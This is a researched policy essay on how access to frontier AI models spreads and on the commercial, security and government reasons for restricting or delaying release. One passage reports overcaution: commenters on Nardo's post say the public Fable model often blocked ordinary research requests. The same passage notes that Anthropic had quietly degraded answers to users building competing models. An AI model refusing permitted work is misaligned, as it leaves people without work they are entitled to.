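# How fast access to advanced AI spreads, and what restricted release does to that spread

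## What it means for an AI capability to be available

An artificial intelligence (AI) model that writes text or computer code is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by a long and expensive training run. To use the model, someone has to load the file onto suitable chips and send it a request. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train most of the frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. A capability is something a model can do well enough to matter, such as finding security flaws in a program. Who gets to use a capability, and how soon, affects matters outside the industry, such as whether the people who defend computer networks have it before the people who attack them, or whether a firm in Nairobi works with the same tools as a firm in San Francisco.

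### The assumption of instant access

Many arguments about AI assume that a new capability reaches everyone as soon as it exists. The policy writer Anton Leicht disputes this assumption in his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*. He describes it as the view that market pressure will soon make AI abundant, that success will depend on who uses it best, and that firms everywhere will compete using the same capabilities.

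A program is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so each additional customer is nearly all profit. This gave software companies good reason to sell to the whole world, and for some years AI seemed to follow the same pattern. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Does AI Impact Education?*, an interview from autumn 2023, the management professor Ethan Mollick pointed out that people in 169 countries could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, and that staff at Goldman Sachs had access to nothing better than a child in Uganda did. Simon Willison (2024), in a blog post of 9 July, quoted Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, describing the models inside AI laboratories as "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free.

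The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took the remark mainly as a sign that no big leap was coming. That reading deserves some weight, because a small gap between laboratory and public can mean either that developers release quickly or that they have made little progress since the last release. In the second case, the gap will widen if progress suddenly speeds up.

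Thompson (2026), in *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban*, reports that GPT-4 existed in the laboratory on 31 August 2022 and appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, 195 days later. It took 309 days from the same date before all software developers could build on it without special approval. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release.

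The comparison with software was also weaker than it looked, because every answer from a large model uses chip time. Leicht argues that leading developers have so little chip time to spare that serving one more customer means serving another less. Efficiency gains make an existing capability cheap within a year or so, but not the newest one, and Leicht says the price of the newest has been rising.

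By late 2026 Murati's description was no longer accurate. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models entirely for internal use.

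### Four dates for one capability

The phrase "the capability is now available" could mean any of four dates, which can be far apart: when the capability first exists inside a laboratory, when some outsiders get hosted access to it, when anyone can download an equivalent, and when a particular user can put it to use.

A developer may start using a capability as soon as it exists, and people outside the laboratory may not hear of it then. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition as too narrow and instead considers whether a model does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure. A model already on sale could also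 meet that test. The objection is fair where oversight is the concern, but the exclusive sense is the relevant one for questions of timing, meaning a developer's use of a model before releasing it or instead of releasing it.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models may only ever be used inside the company that built them. Others are released after a delay. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and according to Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the public would not get that model for months. People can also receive what a capability produces without having access to the capability. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann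 hypothesis. The public could read the proof but could not use the model.

Hosted access means the model stays on the developer's servers and outsiders send it requests over the internet, either through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can refuse a customer, monitor how customers use the model, or withdraw the service. The first outside users are often a small, selected group whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

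Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run, and that the developer cannot recall. A substitute is another model good enough for the same task, and the date that matters here is when one is released with open weights. A rival may release one even if the original developer never publishes its own weights.

Even then, a user may be unable to use the file. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility, and groups the obstacles to access into resources, technical usability and utility (whether a model handles the user's language, for instance). According to the paper, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in a compressed form, which cost about $200,000. At its original precision and with the longest inputs, it needs twelve, which cost about $300,000, not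 including servers. Users without that money can rent chips or pay another company to host the model, but they still need the skill and permission to do so.

Price is not always what keeps people from using a more advanced model. One Useful Thing's *What OpenAI did* recounts that in May 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release, nearly everyone in Mollick's audiences raised a hand when he asked who used ChatGPT. When he asked about GPT-4, then a $20-a-month upgrade, at most 5% of hands stayed up. A show of hands is a crude measure, but the difference is large.

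A hypothetical case shows how a capability can become available to different people on different dates. Suppose that on 1 February a company finishes training a model that can find exploitable faults in a waterworks' control software. Its own staff use the model from that day. On 1 May the company gives hosted access to forty security firms it has vetted. Four months later, on 1 September, another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. That gap is realistic, since the research group Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. An engineer at a small town's waterworks has no suitable computers and no budget to rent any until the next financial year, so the engineer first runs such a model the following March.

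If a minister announces on 1 June that the capability is available to defenders, that is true for forty firms but not for the waterworks. An official who adds that criminals do not have it is probably right, barring theft. From September the official can no longer safely say this, because a competent criminal can rent chips to run the model, while the waterworks must wait another six months. The developer could choose who got hosted access first, but not who got the capability first after the download date.

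The dates also do not always come in that order. Two of them coincide when a developer publishes a model's weights on the day it announces the model. Hosted access can later end, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts developers' release options into six levels, from closed to open, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

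| Level | What outsiders get | An example from Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no knowledge that the model exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes limited retraining | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
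| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Hosted access in the broad sense covers both the simple interface and the API, since the developer keeps the weights. Open weights cover the bottom two rows, provided anyone can download them. This condition matters because Solaiman treats gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads. Gating works badly with downloads because approved users can share a login or send the weights to a colleague, and the developer can't fully see what they do. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, though an imperfect one.

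Staged release is a planned sequence of steps that makes a model available to more people over time, so it describes movement through the other levels in the list rather than a separate level. The sequence can be cut short. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

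Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards closed release after 2019, and that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be released more openly than powerful ones. But Solaiman's gradient classes a model that sits unused and a model that hundreds of staff use every day as equally closed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats internal use as an influence on release, because a company's decision to use its best system for AI research shapes which products the public later gets, and when.

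### Structured access

The theory behind hosted release comes largely from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). *Structured Access* describes a model as both information, a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does practical work. If a developer shares only information, users learn either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was sometimes offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

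Structured access lets people use an AI model without giving them enough information to modify or reproduce it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, as when a developer trains it so that it never learns a dangerous skill, and others are procedural, such as checks on applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model to remove its safeguards or by building a copy without them.

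Hosting a model lets its developer control who uses it and for what. With GPT-3, OpenAI sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, those it banned (spam, for example) and those it judged case by case. It could enforce these rules because every request passed through its own servers, where it could monitor use and block offenders. A host can also cap the number of requests, offer different tiers to different users, and change the rules later. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this control to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are plain it is too late to reverse them. A developer who discovers serious harm can restrict a hosted service or close it.

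Releasing downloadable weights removes nearly all of the developer's control. Users can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor them, and can retrain it, share it and keep it indefinitely. Engineers have tried to build some control into the file through licence keys, encrypted weights that perform well only for holders of a secret key, and networks that stop working properly if altered. Shevlane thinks locally run models are hard to control and recommends these methods mainly where hosting is impossible, as in a self-driving car that may lack an internet connection.

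Even when a developer hosts a model, its capabilities can spread through distillation, in which a customer collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. Request caps slow distillation but don't rule it out. A more basic limit is that structured access gives a developer control over only its own model, so a rival can still train an equivalent independently.

Shevlane considers the objection that restricted release concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the decisions they make. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release distributes less power than people suppose. Each user gains the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it, and the strong may gain most from it. Shevlane's example is that making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people.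 This argument is persuasive about collective decisions, but it is less reassuring to a customer who depends on the service, because anyone able to compel the developer can also have access cut off. Foreign users of Claude Mythos learned this in June 2026, when the US government shut down access worldwide (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

### What the evidence has to settle

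A developer that hosts its own model can restrict a capability, but whether the restriction does any good depends largely on how long it lasts before a leak, distillation or a competitor's own work ends it. Months are an imperfect measure of this because, as Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the same number of months means a larger gap in what models can do as progress speeds up.

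A restriction's effect also depends on whom it delays. A rule aimed at criminals may delay a water utility for longer than it delays them, and it may barely slow a well-funded state.

Defenders may or may not use the delay before general release to repair software, but the developer has the model throughout. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a post in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said it had let OpenAI bring some of its plans forward by six months. A delay meant to protect the public may mainly lengthen the developer's lead, though it is unclear how often this happens.

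## Reasons to release a model and reasons to hold it back

Training a frontier model costs a company an enormous sum, and until 2026 companies usually tried to earn it back by selling access to anyone who would pay. They now also have several reasons to restrict access, some public-spirited and some commercial. Because both kinds can lead to the same restricted release, outsiders often can't tell which was decisive.

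### Misuse and copying

A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Leicht describes an order of release that responds to this danger. Defenders get the model first and repair what they can. Customers whom the developer trusts not to commit crimes with it come next, and everyone else may have to wait until a better model exists. The argument for restricting release is strongest when no other model has the capability, because a criminal whom the developer turns away can't get it from another model.

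Often another model does have the same capability. In mid-2026 Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported on two security evaluations that found Chinese systems level with the best US models on cybersecurity. If attackers can use a comparable model, restricting the American one mainly hinders honest customers. Leicht would rather reduce the danger itself, for instance by screening the manufacture of biological material, so that developers have less reason to restrict their models. But such measures take time, and a developer with a dangerous model has to decide what to do with it before they are in place.

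Developers also fear distillation. Leicht thinks that companies six to nine months behind the leaders, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to it, and that it requires more or less unrestricted access to a leader's API. A developer that has only six months before someone copies its model will struggle to recover its research costs, so it has reason to check its customers' identities and limit what they can do. Developers also worry that someone might steal model weights from a poorly secured foreign data centre.

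Leicht reports that many employees of the leading developers see distillation as a technical problem that better monitoring and usage policies would solve. If they are right, a developer can catch the copiers and keep everyone else as customers. Restricting release turns away honest customers too, which loses some of the income the restriction is meant to protect, so it pays only if copying would cost the developer more than those customers would spend.

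### Scarce computing power

A chip can't answer a customer's request and train the next model at the same time. Leicht reports that the shortage has already made developers cut back what they offer and made Anthropic seek capacity from a rival. The investment firm inter.capital, citing SpaceX's share-offering documents, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX, which has its own AI business, $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus computing clusters. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

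Under such a shortage, a new country or group of customers is no longer clearly worth pursuing. The developer has to meet local rules, adapt its product and find the chips, though Leicht grants that entering a market still brings goodwill and future demand. The US government may also want American firms served first. A recent proposal, the GAIN Act, would have given American buyers first refusal on American chips, and Leicht expects similar demands about access to models.

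A company that is short of chips can raise its prices or cap each customer's use instead of withholding a model, so scarcity is a better explanation for high prices than for secrecy. The need to pay for the chips also creates pressure to sell. According to inter.capital, Anthropic has disclosed commitments of about $145 billion to three suppliers of computing power, so its revenue from usage has to keep up with a bill fixed by contract. It owes that money whether or not the public can use its best model. Scarcity favours holding a model back only when the company has a use for the chips that is worth more than customers would pay.

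### Keeping the model for the company's own use

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer's best strategy depends on its lead. A developer with a long lead should sell access to its model at a high markup, because customers have no comparable alternative. If several developers are roughly level, access becomes cheap and the profit moves to whoever builds the best products on the models or owns the computers that run them.

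Big Technology places OpenAI and Anthropic between those cases, with a narrow lead over perhaps five or six competitors. Such a company expects to eventually compete on products anyway. If it sells its best model, any software firm can build with that model, including firms whose business the company hopes to take. If it keeps the model to itself for a while, it can build products that firms using last year's model couldn't match. Both companies already sell their own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool.

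A model that speeds up AI research helps its owner build the next model sooner, and selling it would give competitors the same help.

Big Technology itself raises the main objections. Holding back the best models would probably destroy the developers' API revenue just as they prepare to sell shares to the public, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has disavowed the idea, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands." The revenue objection is stronger, because Altman's assurance is easy to give and is more about whether OpenAI will release its models than when. Thibault Sottiaux's remark about the advantage OpenAI drew from Astra before its general release shows that a company can benefit from using a model itself for some months and still sell it afterward. The desire for that advantage is therefore a much better reason to delay a release than to keep a model secret permanently.

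### The months in which a model earns its cost

Delay also costs developers money. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in June 2026 that a developer recovers a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, while the model is still among the best (quoted in Willison, 2026). Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, he argued, so every week of delay uses up part of that short earning period.

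Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until a rival matches it, then almost nothing. If the rival needs four months, the developer earns $8 billion and makes a $2 billion profit. If the developer delays release by six weeks, it has only two and a half months before the rival catches up, so it earns $5 billion and loses $1 billion.

This calculation assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the release. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Leicht distinguishes slower frontier developers that do all their own work from followers that depend on seeing what the leaders have done, and perhaps on distilling their models. Ball's argument holds in full against an independent rival. But a rival that has to copy can't start until the model is on sale, so in the example the developer would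 still get its four months and its $8 billion, only six weeks later. Real competitors are probably a mixture, so a delay would cost the developer money, but less than Ball suggests. Ball has an interest in the question, because he is to build a team at OpenAI to shape the company's policy on frontier AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Other figures suggest a short earning period too. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that the average frontier model stays in first place for 41 days. Customers also leave quickly, so a developer that skips a release can't count on them to wait. Five months after customers start using a model, about 40% at most are still using it, and sometimes 10% or less, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary business software.

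Investors add to the pressure to release. Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions reports that it will aim for $2 trillion when it goes public. That would be about 31 times its annualised revenue in July, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Morningstar advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. When the US government began to delay releases in June 2026, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the news was "hugely bearish", because investors may pay less for a company whose best products reach the market late.

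Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI. This obligation allows the company to forgo some income for the sake of safety, though it still has to pay for computing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares lower because of the obligation.

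### Who gains power from a restriction

Some critics object to restricted access whatever the motive. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) opposed proposals to license the development of frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't be misused, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is therefore to deny people direct use of the model and offer them a narrow, supervised service. But people with the full model can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so they pull further ahead of everyone who has only the service.

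Howard thinks such an imbalance can't last peacefully, because anyone who cares about money or power will want the full model and will steal it, bribe someone for it, take a job that comes with access, or train an equivalent. The restriction would then mainly limit the people who obey it. Howard would instead regulate harmful uses, protect sensitive facilities, and let many well-meaning people use powerful models to find and counter threats.

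Training a comparable model, one of Howard's ways for outsiders to get around restriction, has become harder since 2023. Howard put the cost at around $100 million, which a large company or most governments could afford. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht roughly estimates that a coalition of allied countries would need $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers a whole programme, including data centres and staff, but few organisations could pay anything like it. This weakens Howard's claim that restriction is futile and supports the claim that it concentrates power, because fewer outsiders can build their own models.

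The weaker part of Howard's case is his confidence that defenders will outnumber and outperform attackers. Most people are not criminals, but a few attackers with a sufficiently dangerous tool could do great harm before anyone found a defence.

Andrew Ng, formerly of Google's Brain research team, made a more commercial version of the complaint in June 2026. Anthropic had restricted the use of its Claude Fable 5 model for building competing language models. At first it secretly weakened the model's answers to people who seemed to be doing such research, but after protests it agreed to tell them when it did so. Ng accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons but thought Anthropic was using a safety argument here to hinder competitors, much as if Microsoft forbade its customers to write rival software with its tools. Anthropic argued that faster AI research is itself dangerous in other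 hands. That could be true, but a company with no interest in safety would also have good reason to impose the same rule.

### What governments want

Governments usually say they want a model held back to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and hostile states. The White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, reportedly because of concern about cybersecurity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Leicht suspects a less public motive as well. An intelligence agency with a stock of secret software flaws would like to know which of them a new model can find, so that it can exploit those before others fix them.

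Control over access is also useful in negotiations. Leicht points out that the Trump administration likes to combine unrelated disputes, as when American negotiators brought food safety standards into a technology agreement with the United Kingdom. A government that can switch off a foreign country's AI may eventually threaten to do so in a trade dispute.

For a government, the first argument against restriction is competition with China. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, warned that the United States had chosen to win a race through innovation and would depart from that strategy "at our peril". Axios, which reports the remark, notes that American developers could face a government speed limit that Chinese developers do not. Denying a model to a rival state does little if the rival has one nearly as good, and it may send customers to the rival. Chinese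 models already held several of the top places in the usage ranking of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

Ball also argues that companies are building data centres that can cost $100 billion on the assumption that they will serve the whole world, and that nobody would build them to serve a hundred firms on a government list. A restriction meant to protect the American lead could therefore shrink the industry that produces that lead.

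Allied governments whose access depends on Washington have reason to look for another supplier, though they have few good ones. Leicht argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that they should host data centres for American developers and ask in return for a written guarantee of the same commercial access that American customers get. A developer that had signed such contracts and depended on the data centres would then lobby its government against cutting the ally off. The interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that this would help much in a crisis, and Leicht largely accepted the point. The guarantee would protect an ally from being shut out of a product on general sale in the United States, but would do less for access to models that only selected firms can use.

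The alternatives are harder. Leicht's $500 billion project would need about three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips, and the US government could block their export. An allied effort to publish open models a few months behind the leaders would be politically easier only if the US government tolerated it, and Leicht doubts that it would. Such models would give American defenders about four months before everyone had each new capability, and American companies the same four months to sell it. For now, the threat that allies will go elsewhere is mostly a threat to use Chinese open models, and it grows with each interruption of American supply.

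Governments don't need a clear legal power to influence a release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request, and that the government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Fortune, 2026), while a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Whether such requests amount to licensing matters less to a developer than the uncertainty they create, because it can plan around a fixed waiting period more easily than around a request that may come at any time.

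### Five sources of a gap between insiders and outsiders

All these motives affect how far people outside a company fall behind its staff. In *Model access for third-parties*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Nardo (2026) examines this gap for safety researchers, auditors and others who work on AI risks from outside the leading companies. Nardo ranks five sources of the gap by their likely harm, and most of them apply to ordinary customers too.

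The worst form of restriction is non-release, where a company never offers its best model to outsiders or offers it only to chosen partners such as the military. Delay is the next worst. Nardo expects delays to grow because governments are slow and more capable models need more checks, although the desire for revenue will push companies to release sooner.

Safeguards are a subtler source of unequal access, because the public version of a model may refuse requests that the internal version would answer. Nardo doubted that this mattered much yet, since safety researchers hadn't complained. Several then complained in the comments. One, who works on strategy at the research organisation Forethought, reported that Fable had blocked requests fairly often over about five days of reviewing documents and thinking questions through. These reports are anecdotal, but they weaken Nardo's argument.

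The remaining two sources are cost, including limits on how much a customer may use, and restrictions on tuning (further training for a particular task). Nardo expects the price of the best models to rise but thinks charitable funders could cover it, especially if they invest in computing companies now so their wealth rises with the price. Nardo also expects that a model its owner has prepared well for internal work will do well at most outside work, even without further tuning. A commenter pointed out that this holds for people who use a model to get work done. But people who study the model itself need to retrain it and look inside it, and ordinary hosted access doesn't let them.

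Nardo forecasts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. To show what that lag could mean, the post uses figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress, for how many times faster software research would go with AI than without it.

| Date in the forecast | With the best internal model | With a model three months older | With a model six months older |
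|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

A three-month delay would leave outsiders working at roughly 70% of the insiders' speed in June 2028, and at about 5% by May 2029. These figures depend entirely on a forecast of explosive progress, and Nardo thinks the real gap would be smaller, because outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than it does software research.

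Nardo also thought it plausible that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation on general sale. Nardo considered it more likely than not that companies would keep AI systems better than any human researcher internal until they had built superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A commenter asked how the companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The commenter wrote that they might one day earn money in ways other than selling access, but that this seemed a long way off.

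In reply, Nardo put the chance that this was the last generation to go on general sale, meaning that pretty much anyone could buy access, at perhaps 10%. Even without new releases, revenue could grow for a time as more people took up existing models. Companies could also show investors their unreleased models in private, or the government might pay for development. OpenAI has since put Astra on general sale, so that outcome hasn't happened at OpenAI.

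Another commenter suggested that companies could keep their largest model to themselves and sell smaller ones trained with its help, which would get steadily better and cheaper. This seems closer to what companies will want to do. To grow revenue, a company has to sell something better than it sold last season and better than its competitors sell now, but it doesn't have to sell the best model it has. The objection is therefore a good argument against a halt to releases, but it does little to rule out a lasting gap between the models companies keep and those they sell.

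### Whether a leader's advances stay with it

How much a company gains by holding back a model depends on whether its advances leak out anyway. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that AI would at some point undergo a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). "Fast" meant over weeks or hours, and "local" meant within one project, while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was.

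Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements and uses them to improve its tools further, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that a company that talked about return on investment probably didn't believe in its own plan.

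Hanson used Douglas Engelbart as a historical test. Engelbart's team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and he wanted to build computer tools that would help the team build better ones. The team understood much of what was coming, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. This is also a reason to release a model, since a company that hides its tools learns only from its own staff.

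Hanson listed conditions that make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. Leaks of information reduce the winner's lead, and so do shared standards, which make leaked information easier to use. The lead grows when laws stop competitors from sharing. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread less unequally than earlier great changes mainly because information had become harder to contain.

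Yudkowsky answered that AI systems of different designs can't easily exchange what they have learned, because two programs that each form a concept of an apple store it in different ways. Programmers in 2008 found it easier to let a new system learn from raw data than to import knowledge from an old one. He argued that improvements to a system's own code would be just as hard to pass on, so a project that began to improve itself would keep the gains and build on them. Hanson replied that researchers with grand visions do choose incompatible designs, but that commercial developers work hard to match standards and share parts. He called locality, or whether gains would stay within one project, the main disagreement. If progress came mostly from accumulated content that many developers could share, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project leaving the others behind.

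Events since then have supported Hanson more than Yudkowsky on this point. Most leading language models build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Distillation transfers what one company's model has learned to another company's model, which is close to the exchange that Yudkowsky thought so difficult. The best open models have recently been only months behind the best closed models on sale.

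But much of that leakage happens through public releases and published research. Leicht observes that followers who learn by copying the leaders need access to the leaders' models, and doubts that those models will remain available. If companies use their best models mainly to build the next ones, and sell only weaker versions, followers will have less to copy. A leader could then keep its advances to itself, much as Yudkowsky expected, but because it restricts access rather than because the designs are incompatible.

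## Models of what a delay achieves, and for whom

Even a leading developer that keeps its newest methods secret can't keep its older capabilities to itself for long, because training a model to any fixed standard gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price. Restricting a model therefore at best delays the spread of its capabilities, and several researchers have tried to work out what that delay is worth and who has to wait.

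### How capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Two trends lower the cost of training. The number of calculations AI chips do per dollar has roughly doubled every two years, and researchers keep finding methods that need fewer calculations for the same result. In image recognition, the number needed halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. In the formal model that Pilz and colleagues use, performance depends on the number of calculations used in training, which depends on spending. Both trends therefore raise the performance achievable at every level of spending over time.

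The rising curve has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, for the richest developer as much as for anyone else (the performance effect).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training efficiency quadruples every year and that a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train. Two years later, a company with about $63 million can train an equivalent model, and after five years a laboratory with about $1 million can. If the leader is still spending $1 billion then, it gets a model that would have cost about $1 trillion at the start. It still has a thousand times the small laboratory's resources, so it has moved on to newer capabilities, which begin to spread too.

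In practice the lead can grow or shrink. It has grown as leaders have raised their spending faster than others and shared less of their work. For example, OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. The lead shrinks when performance nears a ceiling, because extra spending brings no useful advantage and followers catch up. This has happened with reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Near such a ceiling, defenders can no longer count on having better models than attackers, although a rich defender can still run more copies.

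The basic version of this model assumes that people can use only AI systems they have trained themselves. If developers publish weights, others can get access much sooner, because only one organisation needs to be able to afford the training and be willing to publish. In the example, the small laboratory would wait five years for training costs to fall far enough, but only two if the company with $63 million released its weights.

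### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, bases a strategy on the same trend. If a rule applies only to the frontier, its threshold can rise as the largest systems grow, so regulators have few developers to supervise. A rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in any large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch almost everyone and would still miss some bomb-makers. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

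Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, build the best models into widely used defensive software, or help power and water operators rework their security. Much of this doesn't require access to the restricted model. Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly forecast the capability, so better forecasting and later release both lengthen it. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

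In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for lasting restriction. They say terrorists and other rogue actors are less predictable than states, so governments have to limit what these actors can do. They propose keeping advanced chips with legitimate users, guarding model weights and sensitive research, and building safeguards into the models. They cite as precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which rival powers cooperated to keep bomb material from terrorists.

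Toner accepts most of the premises, agreeing that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. She rejects the conclusion that indefinite restriction is the only remedy, because restrictions would become more invasive and less effective as costs fell. But she supports short delays, including the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for some months or years before equivalent models are openly available. She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want only a year or two of delay and are more worried about losing control of AI systems, a danger she sets aside in her argument.

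The disagreement is therefore largely about capabilities for which no good defence exists. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a slightly weaker one. A buffer helps against such a threat only if people can block some other step, such as obtaining the materials. Toner concedes that the buffer may prove too short or the adaptations too hard. Her argument is much stronger for software, where defenders can repair the weakness itself, than for pathogens.

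### Resilience and its obstacles

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Nuclear controls were enormously costly, but they worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no similar bottleneck, and well-resourced adversaries can match the most advanced models within months. To enforce a real barrier, a government would have to restrict open weights and even hosted access, and it would face pressure to extend its control with each new generation of models. A defence that depends on one barrier also fails all at once. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, a society with no other defences will suffer more.

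Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, companies and governments responded with better browsers, automatic testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, anyone has been able to download free testing tools that find flaws far faster than a person can. Defenders have gained from these tools because they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, with 15-year-olds taking major shopping sites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also accept that restricted access might help for a short time.

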